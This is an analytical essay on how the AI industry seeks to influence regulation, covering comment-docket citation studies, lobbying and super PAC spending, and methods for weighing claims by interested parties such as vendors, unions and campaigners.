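Before a US agency makes a rule, it usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets, each covering one proposed rule or request for information. All 40 dockets were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The researchers dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and also removed near-copies from mass campaigns, leaving 2,664 comments.

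The researchers then used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find the citations, and compared its results with 101 comments they had marked by hand. The model found about 90% of the sentences that cited something, and about 18% of its selections were wrong. These errors are small compared with the differences between groups, unless the model did much worse with one group's style of writing.

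| Commenter | Citations in a comment of typical length | Share of cited research that was its own | Share of that research in preprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 9.6 | 40.3% | 38.5% |
| Civil society group | 9.3 | 13.7% | 48.6% |
| Government body | 8.6 | 15.6% | 18.5% |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.6% | 28.6% |
| Business | 4.0 | 15.6% | 64.1% |
| Individual | 2.5 | not reported | not reported |

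Businesses mostly cited websites. In texts of equal length, universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited roughly three times as many legal sources as businesses did, so some companies may rely on their associations to support arguments with sources.

Commenters of every kind cited their own organizations, and more than half did so at least once. But 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and nine universities, made 55% of all self-citations.

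Businesses cited their own research 117 times, and 75 of those citations (the 64.1% in the table) were to preprints, which had not yet passed peer review. This is weaker evidence against businesses than it looks, because AI researchers routinely publish preprints first, and 42% of all the research citations in the study were to preprints. Overall, businesses were no more likely than others to cite preprints once the researchers adjusted for comment length and differences between organizations. They did not make these adjustments for the 64.1%, so a few companies could account for most of the 75 preprint citations. The researchers present the figure as a pattern for further study, but their discussion goes further and says that businesses refer to their own research most often, when the table shows that universities do.

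### Do comments produce information capture?

Information capture, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described in 2010, is influence gained by controlling the volume, complexity or source of the evidence that reaches a regulator. A well-funded participant sends an agency more technical material than other groups can answer, and the agency comes to depend on the sender. Tran and colleagues found that AI companies' public comments cite few technical sources, so they doubt that comments alone produce information capture. They see more danger in the few organizations, of several kinds, that keep citing their own work.

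Their doubt is reasonable, but citation counts are a poor measure of a company's information advantage. Most of what only a frontier company knows is unpublished, such as its internal test results. The company can describe those results in a comment without citing anything, and then nobody can check them. A comment with few citations can give its author more control over the evidence than one with fifty. Comparing comments at equal length also leaves out one of Wagner's concerns, that a company can overwhelm an agency by writing more. Businesses submitted 709 of the comments, more than any other group.

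The researchers also acknowledge that they did not record how commenters used each citation, what the cited websites contained or whether any regulator was persuaded. They call civil society groups "honest brokers", meaning people who widen the choices before a regulator, because these groups cited many kinds of source. But the data do not show which policies each comment favoured, and a campaign group can cite many kinds of source in support of a single demand.

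Studies disagree about whether comments change rules. Tran and colleagues cite research that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, but also computational studies that found at best a weak link between what commenters requested and what the rules contained. Alexander Love analyzed 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of the references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite a comment in order to reject it, partly to protect themselves in court.

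Companies have other ways to reach officials. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials pay attention to. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the management of information. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals too much. Interviews can identify possible methods but can't show how well they work, and these took place before most of the spending and lobbying of 2025 and 2026. A later paper, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane and colleagues, 2026), sets out to map industry interference in AI policy, and Tran and colleagues cite it on companies' influence through the media.

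Spending on direct lobbying is easier to measure than influence. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, according to NPR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic, which asks for more regulation, spent $1.56 million, more than four times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI, which has usually asked for less regulation, spent $1.02 million that quarter. NPR discloses in the article that Anthropic is one of its financial supporters.

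### Public and private positions

The best-documented gap between a frontier company's public and private positions concerns the EU's AI Act. In May and June 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman toured world capitals and repeatedly spoke of the need for global AI regulation. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) shows what the company had asked for a year earlier, based on documents the European Commission released under freedom of information rules.

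In June 2022 three OpenAI employees met Commission officials and said they were worried that the Act would treat general-purpose AI as high-risk by default. In a seven-page white paper sent to officials that September, the company wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", though people could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI opposed an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for a person's work. It thought it was enough to label such content and tell users they were dealing with a machine. It also asked for exceptions for minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions that a person would then review.

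Some of these requests were sensible. The company wanted to make quick safety updates to a system without waiting for a new assessment. The FDA's change control plans are meant to solve the same problem for medical devices. A system that drafts job advertisements is also much less dangerous than one that decides whom to hire.

The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and placed lighter duties on the makers of large general-purpose models. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI's lobbying may not have caused the change.

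OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers had requested its views, that the Act had changed substantially since then, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The dates partly support this defence. OpenAI wrote the white paper before it released ChatGPT, and in May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to require licences only for the most powerful systems. A company can consistently support licensing a future model while opposing special duties for GPT-3.

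The white paper described OpenAI's safety measures as "industry-leading" and seemed to offer them as a reason not to classify its models as high-risk. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, complained that companies boast about such measures but refuse when legislators propose to make them the legal minimum. An official familiar with the 2022 meeting also said that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". A company gives up nothing by supporting regulation in general if it objects to each specific rule. OpenAI did accept the duty to label content, so this criticism only partly fits its behaviour.

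The second case is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the White House Accord for the company. He and his wife had also given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that was spending millions to elect members of Congress who oppose restrictions on AI, according to Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*. The two acts are compatible if Brockman thinks that companies should accept voluntary federal commitments but that most binding rules go too far. That position is close to what OpenAI proposed in March 2025, but it is harder to reconcile with the federal safety rules that the company's executives had begun to call for in public. However, the donation was the couple's own, and a company's president can disagree with its policy.

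If a company's lobbying contradicts its public statements, regulators cannot rely on those statements to predict what it will do when a bill reaches committee. But even a clear contradiction does not show which position is wrong. If OpenAI had secretly opposed every rule it praised, GPT-3 might still not have deserved to be called high-risk. A contradiction can also have an innocent cause, such as a change of mind or a disagreement between departments.

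### Political spending in 2025 and 2026

Two networks did most of the AI industry's election spending. Both rely on super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they work independently of candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no freeze on state laws without adequate federal ones |
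| Largest known donors | Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million together), Marc Andreessen ($25 million), Ben Horowitz ($25 million) | Anthropic ($40 million, not for elections) |
| Committee for Democratic races | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Committee for Republican races | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Affiliate with undisclosed donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

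Andreessen and Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. Leading the Future raised $50.3 million in 2025, according to NOTUS, and Leading the Future (2026) reported another $25 million for the first quarter of 2026. In April, the network reported a much larger total of more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The difference may be pledges or money given to Build American AI, but outsiders can't tell because that group does not have to name its donors.

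Public First Action says it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic (2026) has given it $40 million in two donations, both on condition that none of the money influences an election. The sums make it plausible that the group kept to this condition. Anthropic had given only $20 million by June, so other donors must have supplied about $60 million, more than twice the roughly $24 million that Public First Action had given its super PACs, according to election filings available by early November. But Anthropic's donations can pay for staff and research, which frees other donors' money for campaigns, and the law does not require Public First Action to name those donors. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports that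 Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PAC, which is allowed to spend it on elections.

The most expensive contest was June's Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped write the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law and also campaigned on AI safety. If Leading the Future wanted an opponent of such laws in the seat, it failed, but the researcher Molly White told NPR that the purpose was more to warn other candidates.

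An early advertisement against Bores opposed state laws, predicting a "chaotic patchwork" that would crush innovation. But a later one attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir, whose software US immigration authorities use. Wright points out in *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations* that some of the industry forces condemned in the later advertisement had paid for it. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, is among Leading the Future's backers.

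Many of the advertisements did not mention AI. Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns by the two networks in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Leading the Future funded a video praising a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA" and another praising Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees ran both pro-Trump and anti-Trump advertisements, depending on the voters. In another Gober advertisement, the closest thing to AI policy was his support for technology investment to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

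Build American AI used the argument about China more directly. WIRED (2026) found that the group paid social media influencers to promote American AI and gave them sample lines. In one, the speaker has just learned that China is trying to beat the United States and worries that China could get personal data "from me and my kids". A paid script that presents an industry's argument as a parent's own discovery misleads viewers about whose argument they are hearing, even if the danger from China is real.

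The Campaign Legal Center, a government ethics group, alleges that Think Big and American Mission each sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies, concealing who made the advertisements. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that both companies were registered on the same day and gave mail centers as their addresses.

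AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, by White's count. The money seems to have bought little. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the networks became cautious after the primaries, and that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on such a race, $4.8 million to support a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, failed to win the seat. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

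The advertisements are weak evidence of whether the donors believe their moral arguments, because a campaign uses whatever wins votes, and polls show that Americans of both parties distrust AI. The advertisements do show that neither network expected its arguments about AI to persuade voters on their own. The donations are better evidence of what the donors want. Andreessen Horowitz argues publicly for light regulation, invests in companies that would benefit from it, and pays to elect candidates who support it. This consistency suggests that the firm means what it says about policy. It is not evidence that light regulation is safe, because the firm would gain from light regulation whether or not it is safe.

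### Does Anthropic use fear to burden its rivals?

Supporters of light regulation make the opposite accusation against Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that the company was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and that the resulting state laws were damaging startups. They claim that Anthropic frightens legislators into adopting rules that it can afford to follow but smaller companies can't.

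The economic reasoning behind the accusation is sound. If complying with a law costs every developer $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but only 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. *Law Proofing the Future* adds that legislators who know little about a technology seek advice from people who understand it, and in AI these people are mostly at the dominant companies. A large company could influence a rule this way without dishonesty, since its experts may recommend what the company already does, which is cheap for it and expensive for a competitor that works differently.

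The laws Anthropic has supported fit the theory badly. SB 53 requires only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, and Amodei cited the exemption for smaller developers when he answered Sacks. The cost therefore falls on Anthropic and its largest competitors, including Google and Meta, which can afford it at least as easily as Anthropic can. The waiting period Amodei proposed in November 2026 would apply first to whichever company had the most capable model. Wei's experts mostly feared that industry would get weak rules, which is the opposite of what Sacks described. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator partly because of the risk of capture, concedes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers to competition.

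Anthropic could still gain in less obvious ways. A startup that grows past $500 million would have to meet all the duties, possibly while losing money. Stricter rules may also make customers more willing to buy from a company known for safety. And the exemption in SB 53 does not show what Anthropic would ask for in a federal law that put outside evaluators inside every frontier company. Those evaluators could cost a newcomer much more than publishing a document. The accusation would be much stronger if Anthropic had lobbied against exemptions for small companies or had lobbied for tests that only its own methods could pass.

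Anthropic's accusers also have financial interests. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups that would have to obey the rules once they grew large enough. Anthropic's leaders could also be sincerely afraid and still profit from saying so. In that case, their fear would be neither a good reason to reject the rules nor a sufficient reason to adopt them.

### When is an ethics office only symbolic?

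Companies often point to an internal ethics or safety team as proof that they mean what they say. The signatories of the White House Accord have promised to form such teams, so it matters whether a team has any power.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied the equal-opportunity offices and complaint procedures that American employers set up after the civil rights laws of the 1960s. Some changed how employers treated people, but others did very little. Edelman found that judges came to accept the existence of an office as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether it worked. Officials who check compliance with the Accord could make the same mistake, because it is much easier to confirm that a team exists than to confirm that anyone listens to it.

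Researchers and critics have proposed several signs that an ethics office is merely symbolic. It can't delay a release, or it hears about a product only after the company has announced the date. Its head reports to the executive whose products it reviews. Its budget is small compared with the promises made about it, it never publishes an unwelcome finding, and people who raise objections lose influence or their jobs. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali and colleagues, draws on interviews with people who do this work. The interviewees described struggling to get attention in companies organized around product launches, where managers reward what they can measure and frequent reorganizations break up working relationships. Those who raised concerns often did so at personal risk.

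A promise of resources is the easiest of these to check, at least for people inside the company. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team, called Superalignment, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of the leaders wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never received the promised computing power and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research groups. Safety researchers who work beside the engineers may hear about problems sooner, but this arrangement also prevents outsiders from verifying the original promise, because they can't tell how much of a shared computer cluster goes to safety.

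The other signs can make an office look stronger or weaker than it is. An office that has never blocked a product may be powerless, or engineers may fix problems early because they expect it to block the product otherwise. A company can also let its office cancel a minor product to build a reputation, but overrule it on an important one. Anthropic's delay of its next model in November 2026 is better evidence than an organization chart, because the company lost time in a close race. A list of the office's recommendations and what the company did about each would be even better.

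## How much should a claim count when the speaker profits from it?

Motivated advocacy is argument that people choose or believe because it serves their interests. Companies, doctors' organizations, unions and safety groups accuse one another of it, often correctly. Even when the accusation is correct, the speaker may be sincere and the claim may be true. A regulator mostly needs to know whether the claim is true.

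### Sincerity, motive and truth

Suppose an executive tells a regulator that her company's diagnostic tool is safe without a doctor's check. She is sincere if she believes this, and motivated if the prospect of profit led her to believe it or say it. The claim is true if patients do at least as well without the check. She may be sincere, motivated and right, while a critic with nothing to gain may be sincere and wrong. Private emails may show what executives believe, and a list of shareholders shows who would profit, but only patients' results can show whether the tool is safe.

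People commit the genetic fallacy when they judge a claim true or false by its origin alone, as in "Vinod Khosla has invested in AI medicine, so AI medicine must be unsafe" or "this patients' group has no money at stake, so it must be right". If readers can check an argument for themselves, they don't need to know who made it. For example, the formula for when a doctor's check adds errors gives the same answer whether an investor or a doctor does the arithmetic.

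Readers can't check everything, though. When Harrison.ai reports that it has processed 16 million studies without a serious incident, they have to rely on the company's account of what it looked for. The value of such testimony depends partly on whether the speaker would have said the same thing if it were false, so a financial interest can weaken the evidence without refuting the claim. Many documents contain both argument and testimony. Readers of the JAMA essay can assess its reasoning without knowing about its authors' investments, but they have to trust that it doesn't leave out unfavourable studies.

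*Developing clinical practice guidelines* quotes the Institute of Medicine's definition of a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence professional judgment. Someone who declares a conflict is therefore admitting to that risk without necessarily admitting to bias.

### A vendor's word and a trial result

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how much weight a piece of evidence deserves. If *E* is the evidence, then

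P(safe | *E*) = P(*E* | safe) × P(safe) / [P(*E* | safe) × P(safe) + P(*E* | unsafe) × P(unsafe)].

Suppose a regulator initially gives a tool a 50% chance of being safe. The vendor says it is safe. Vendors like this one would say so 95% of the time if the tool were safe and 85% of the time if it weren't, perhaps because they don't know of the danger or have convinced themselves there is none. That claim raises the probability that the tool is safe to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%.

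Now suppose the vendor runs a prespecified trial, in which researchers fix in advance what will count as success. The trial has an 80% chance of succeeding if the tool is safe and a 5% chance if it isn't. A success raises the probability that the tool is safe to about 94%. The table uses invented numbers to compare this trial with other evidence, and adds a column for a regulator who starts out more doubtful.

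| Evidence | Chance of it if the tool is safe | Chance of it if unsafe | Probability of safety, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor says the tool is safe | 95% | 85% | 53% | 11% |
| One prespecified trial succeeds | 80% | 5% | 94% | 64% |
| The vendor runs five trials and reports only a success | 99.97% | 22.6% | 82% | 33% |
| The vendor runs five trials and reports that just one succeeded | 0.64% | 20.4% | 3% | 0.3% |
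| The vendor says the tool is unsafe | 5% | 15% | 25% | 4% |

An unsafe tool has a 22.6% chance of succeeding by luck at least once in five trials, so a reported success is weaker evidence when the vendor could choose which trial to report. The 82% probability that the tool is safe assumes that the regulator knows the other four trials took place but not how they ended. A regulator who doesn't know about those trials would estimate 94%. If all four failed, the correct figure is 3%, even though the vendor accurately reported a real trial.

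A claim that goes against the speaker's interests is stronger evidence than one that serves them. In the last row, the vendor's statement that its own tool is unsafe halves the probability that the tool is safe, because vendors rarely say this even when it is true, and hardly ever when it is false.

These figures depend on the vendor's habits as well as its interests. If a company claimed safety only 30% of the time when its product was unsafe, its claim would raise the probability that the product is safe from 50% to 76%. A regulator can estimate that rate from the company's past claims. Repetition by other interested speakers adds less than it seems to. Ten vendors like the one in the table would together raise the probability to about 75% if their claims were independent, which they are not when the companies rely on the same few studies.

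### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when such statements are worth listening to. In the paper's example, an applicant, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer has to give her either a demanding job or an easy one. If high ability would make the easy job boring and low ability would make the demanding job stressful, Sally has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

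In most disputes, the speaker and the listener agree about some outcomes but not others. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in such cases the speaker can convey rough but not exact information. The speaker divides the range of possible facts into intervals and says only which interval contains the truth. The more closely the two sides' interests agree, the more informative the talk can be.

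Suppose a tool's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the vendor knows it. The regulator wants to give the tool an amount of freedom equal to that number, and the vendor always wants 0.1 more. If the regulator believed the exact figures vendors reported, every vendor would add 0.1. The regulator would learn to subtract it, vendors would add more, and the figures would soon be useless to the regulator.

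Two vague messages can still work, one meaning "below 0.3" and the other "above 0.3". The regulator answers the first with a freedom of 0.15 and the second with 0.65, the middle of each range. A vendor whose tool scores 0.2 wants 0.3, which is much closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it tells the truth. The boundary is at 0.3 because a vendor with that score wants 0.4, halfway between the two answers. If the vendor wanted only 0.02 more freedom than the regulator would choose, it could credibly report up to five grades of safety. If it wanted at least 0.25 more, no message about safety would be credible.

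The result suggests that a company's assurance deserves more trust when the company and the regulator want to avoid the same outcome. A medical AI company that would go bankrupt after killing hundreds of patients wants to avoid that as much as the regulator does, so its assurance that a product won't cause such a disaster deserves some trust. Its assurance that patients do slightly better without a doctor's check deserves much less, because the company would save the doctor's pay even if patients did slightly worse.

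This theory fails when speakers can lie but face a penalty for it, which is the case *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies. Companies that report crashes to NHTSA, for example, can be prosecuted for a false report, so their crash reports deserve more trust than their advertisements. Farrell and Rabin also remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should.

Listeners can also be too cynical. If a regulator ignores everything that companies say, the companies have no reason to choose their words carefully, and the regulator's cynicism becomes justified. Economists call this outcome babbling. It is always possible in theory, but Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd when the two sides share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. A regulator who ignored all company statements would also miss honest warnings about a product.

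Revealing a speaker's interests does not always help the listener. In *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, Onuchic (2022) models a seller who earns more from some products than from others and chooses what information to give buyers to steer them towards the profitable ones. If buyers can see which products are profitable, steering no longer works, and the seller may have less reason to tell them anything. This is a theoretical possibility, and nobody has shown that it happens when medical journal authors declare their investments. But it is a reason to require facts about a product as well as about the people selling it.

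### When silence counts against a company

The theory is very different when listeners can verify the facts. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analyzed sellers who can withhold information about quality but can't lie about it. Suppose four companies sell tools that detect 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of tumours, and buyers know these figures but not which tool is which. If every company stays silent, buyers assume the average, 75%. The company with the 90% tool therefore gains by publishing its figure. Buyers then expect an average of 70% from the other three, so the company with the 80% tool publishes too. That lowers the expected average to 65%, so the company with the 70% tool also publishes. Buyers then know that the silent company has the 60% tool.

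Economists call this process unraveling. If it always worked, disclosure laws would be unnecessary, because buyers would take a seller's silence as a sign of a bad product. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists the assumptions it requires, including that disclosure is free, that sellers know how good their products are, and that buyers notice silence and draw the right conclusion from it.

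If disclosure is expensive, only sellers whose quality is above a certain level will pay for it, so a silent company may be mediocre rather than terrible. This matters for AI radiology, where a study covering more than a hundred findings costs a lot. Competition can also discourage disclosure. When there are only two sellers, both may stay silent even if disclosure is free, because buyers who could compare the products closely would force prices down.

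Buyers are often not suspicious enough when a seller withholds information. Restaurants generally didn't publish their hygiene results until laws required it, and in 1998 the National Restaurant Association strongly opposed compulsory grade cards in Los Angeles. It would have had little reason to object if diners already assumed the worst about restaurants that disclosed nothing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports the same problem in an experiment. Senders with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence, at least until they had received feedback over many rounds. Senders' expectations of how gullible receivers would be were accurate on average, and the more gullible they expected receivers to be, the more they withheld.

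Sellers can also avoid learning the facts. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work showing that a duty to disclose may lead companies to collect less information. Their example is a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish the results. A disclosure rule therefore works best alongside a duty to test.

Silence is most suspicious when a company certainly has the information, could easily publish it and has no other good reason to keep it private. For example, IIHS lacked driverless mileage for every company but Waymo, though every company knows how far its cars have driven. A company with a few hundred cars might reasonably say that its record is too short to mean much, but a company with a large fleet could not. Companies have a much stronger reason to withhold detailed tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, because publishing them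 could do harm.

### How people come to believe what they argue

Someone who argues for a position may come to believe it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele tested this at four international debating competitions (*Self-Persuasion*, 2021). The organizers randomly assigned debaters to argue for or against a motion and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. The topics included the regulation of big technology companies. Just before the debate, the debaters estimated how likely certain factual statements were to be true, and accurate estimates improved their chance of winning a cash prize. Because the sides were assigned at random, any consistent difference between the two sides' estimates must have been caused by the assignment.

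The 473 debaters leaned towards the facts that suited their assigned side. The two sides' estimates differed by about seven percentage points, compared with a difference of just under five points associated with the debaters' own politics. Debaters were also about six points more confident than their opponents that teams arguing their side in other rooms would win. Before the debate, their assigned side made little difference to how they divided money between charities.

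Hearing the other side for an hour did not clearly narrow these gaps, although debaters could name more of the opposing arguments afterwards. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect either. The gap in factual beliefs was about half as large among the more experienced debaters, but they were just as overconfident in their side. At two of the competitions, the researchers asked about the facts again on the second day, and most of the gap remained.

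Laboratory experiments have generally found larger effects than Schwardmann and colleagues, who calculated that theirs was about a fifth of the average. In a mock lawsuit from 1993, people who argued for opposite sides differed by about $17,700 on a fair settlement and by about $14,500 on what the judge would award. In a 2017 experiment, financial advisers who earned a commission for recommending an investment were 17 percentage points more likely than other advisers to choose it for themselves. An investor who puts a fortune into medical AI probably believes in it, but a financial interest may have helped produce that belief.

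Sincerity is therefore weak evidence of truth. Suppose that 97% of AI company founders would sincerely believe in their product if it were safe, and 90% would if it were not. Learning that a founder is sincere then raises the probability that the product is safe from 50% to only 52%. Self-persuasion is one reason for this, and another is that people who already believe in a product are more likely to found a company to sell it. Companies also have reason to choose believers as spokespeople, since debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side scored higher at the competitions.

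A gap of seven points is too small to explain a complete disagreement about whether a product is safe. It was also measured after 15 minutes of preparation, while employees may spend years at a company. Over that time, they might persuade themselves much more thoroughly, or they might see the product fail and lose faith in it. An employee who has access to the test results and then publicly doubts the product provides much better evidence than a colleague who still believes in it.

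### Sponsorship and study results

Medicine has the best data on whether financial interests affect research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review of 75 papers, compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), so if 60% of the other studies found that a product worked, about 76% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51).

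The sponsored studies were no worse on the standard checks of method, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping participants and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. A regulator who checks only whether a trial followed the usual rules may miss bias from earlier choices, such as comparing a new drug with a weak rival. Part of the difference may also have causes other than bias, because companies have good reason to pay for trials of the products that already look most promising.

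The difference is large enough to justify discounting sponsored research, but too small to justify ignoring it. Suppose that half of all products work, and that independent trials succeed 80% of the time when a product works and 5% of the time when it doesn't. Then 42.5% of independent trials succeed. Suppose also that sponsorship multiplies this rate by 1.27, to about 54%, and that every extra success comes from a product that doesn't work. A product would then have a 74% chance of working after a successful sponsored trial, compared with 94% after a successful independent trial and 53% if the only evidence were the vendor's word.

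*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone, compared with 80% of those funded only partly by industry. Researchers cite striking successes more often than failures, so both figures are probably higher than they would be for trials in general.

Opinion pieces may be affected even more. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, from 2020, also covered opinion pieces and literature reviews. Across all four kinds of document, authors with financial conflicts recommended the product 1.26 times as often. For opinion pieces alone the ratio was 2.62, but the confidence interval ran from 0.91 to 7.55, so the true effect could be anywhere from none to very large. Most of the underlying studies also compared documents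 about different drugs, some of which may have deserved more praise.

Sponsorship does not always bias results in the same direction. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies of these heart disease drugs and found larger effects in the studies without industry sponsorship. A likely reason is that overly optimistic animal studies can lead a company to waste money on human trials, while university researchers may find large effects easier to publish. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions favouring the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others, though chance could explain that difference.

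No one can yet calculate a similar figure for AI products with much confidence. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) examined 36 approved AI products that analyze images of the eye. Seven had no published evidence of how well they performed. The review found 131 studies of the rest, but only about 37% were independent of the manufacturer, and only 11 tested the AI in a way that affected patients' care. It did not report whether the manufacturers' own studies were more favourable. Dreyer and Hillis took their figures on AI for eye care from this review, but it is doubtful that American patients lose out by going without a product that has no published evidence.

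A manufacturer can get flattering results even if everyone involved is honest. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses*, a review of AI for fungal infections, points out that when developers prepare the samples, run the tool and interpret its output, a study measures what expert users can achieve. Ordinary clinicians will make mistakes that the developers didn't. Readers should therefore discount a developer's study more if the tool is hard to use.

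Companies can also restore some of the weight their claims lose by letting independent people make key judgments. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* lists among its authors the chatbot's developer and the president of the foundation that paid for it, but two clinicians with no ties to either judged the potentially dangerous conversations. This makes those judgments more credible, though a reader still has to ask how the conversations were chosen for the clinicians to review.

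Funders may also influence which questions researchers ask. Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues warn in *When There's no Fun in Funding* that ethicists who depend on technology companies' money may study how to use self-driving cars responsibly but never ask whether people need them. A legislator could then read only honest, correct papers and still get a one-sided picture. Herzog and colleagues give examples rather than measurements, so it is unclear how often this happens.

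### Doctors, unions, rivals and safety campaigners

The same reasoning applies to people who ask for more oversight. If a union would call robotaxis dangerous 95% of the time when they were dangerous and 85% of the time when they were safe, its warning raises the probability of danger from 50% to 53%, the same amount that the vendor's assurance raised the probability of safety. A regulator who heard both statements would still put the probability of danger at 50%.

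Professional bodies benefit when their members get more work. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* counts an institution's gain from providing more services as a conflict of interest, alongside direct payments. The 2020 Cochrane review found one study of this kind of conflict, covering 12 breast cancer guidelines. Panels that included radiologists were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, which radiologists carry out. With so few guidelines, the confidence interval for that ratio was wide, from 0.92 to 4.77, and radiologists might also recommend screening because they know more about it.

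A company's rivals are no more neutral than the company itself. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* looked at reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews funded by competitors of the sweetener industry had a high risk of bias, the same proportion as among reviews funded by the sweetener industry. These numbers are tiny, and most of the reviews without industry funding were poor too. But a regulator should be as careful with a vendor's complaint about a competitor's medical AI as with the competitor's praise of it.

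Safety campaigners often have a career or reputation at stake. A group that warns about a danger would lose donors if the danger turned out to be small, and its founders would have to admit they had spent years on a mistake. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* cites a report concluding that researchers who have staked their careers on a theory are likely to resist evidence that their whole field is empty. The same is true of people who have spent years insisting that AI is harmless. These interests are harder to measure than shareholdings, and the 2020 Cochrane review could not determine whether they affect recommendations.

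When we apply the same test to everyone, we should still discount some people's claims more than others'. A nurse who volunteers for a patients' group has much less to lose by being wrong than an investor with a billion dollars at stake, though she may know less about the product. Speakers with little at stake and good access to the facts deserve the most trust, but they are rare in AI because most people with access work for the companies.

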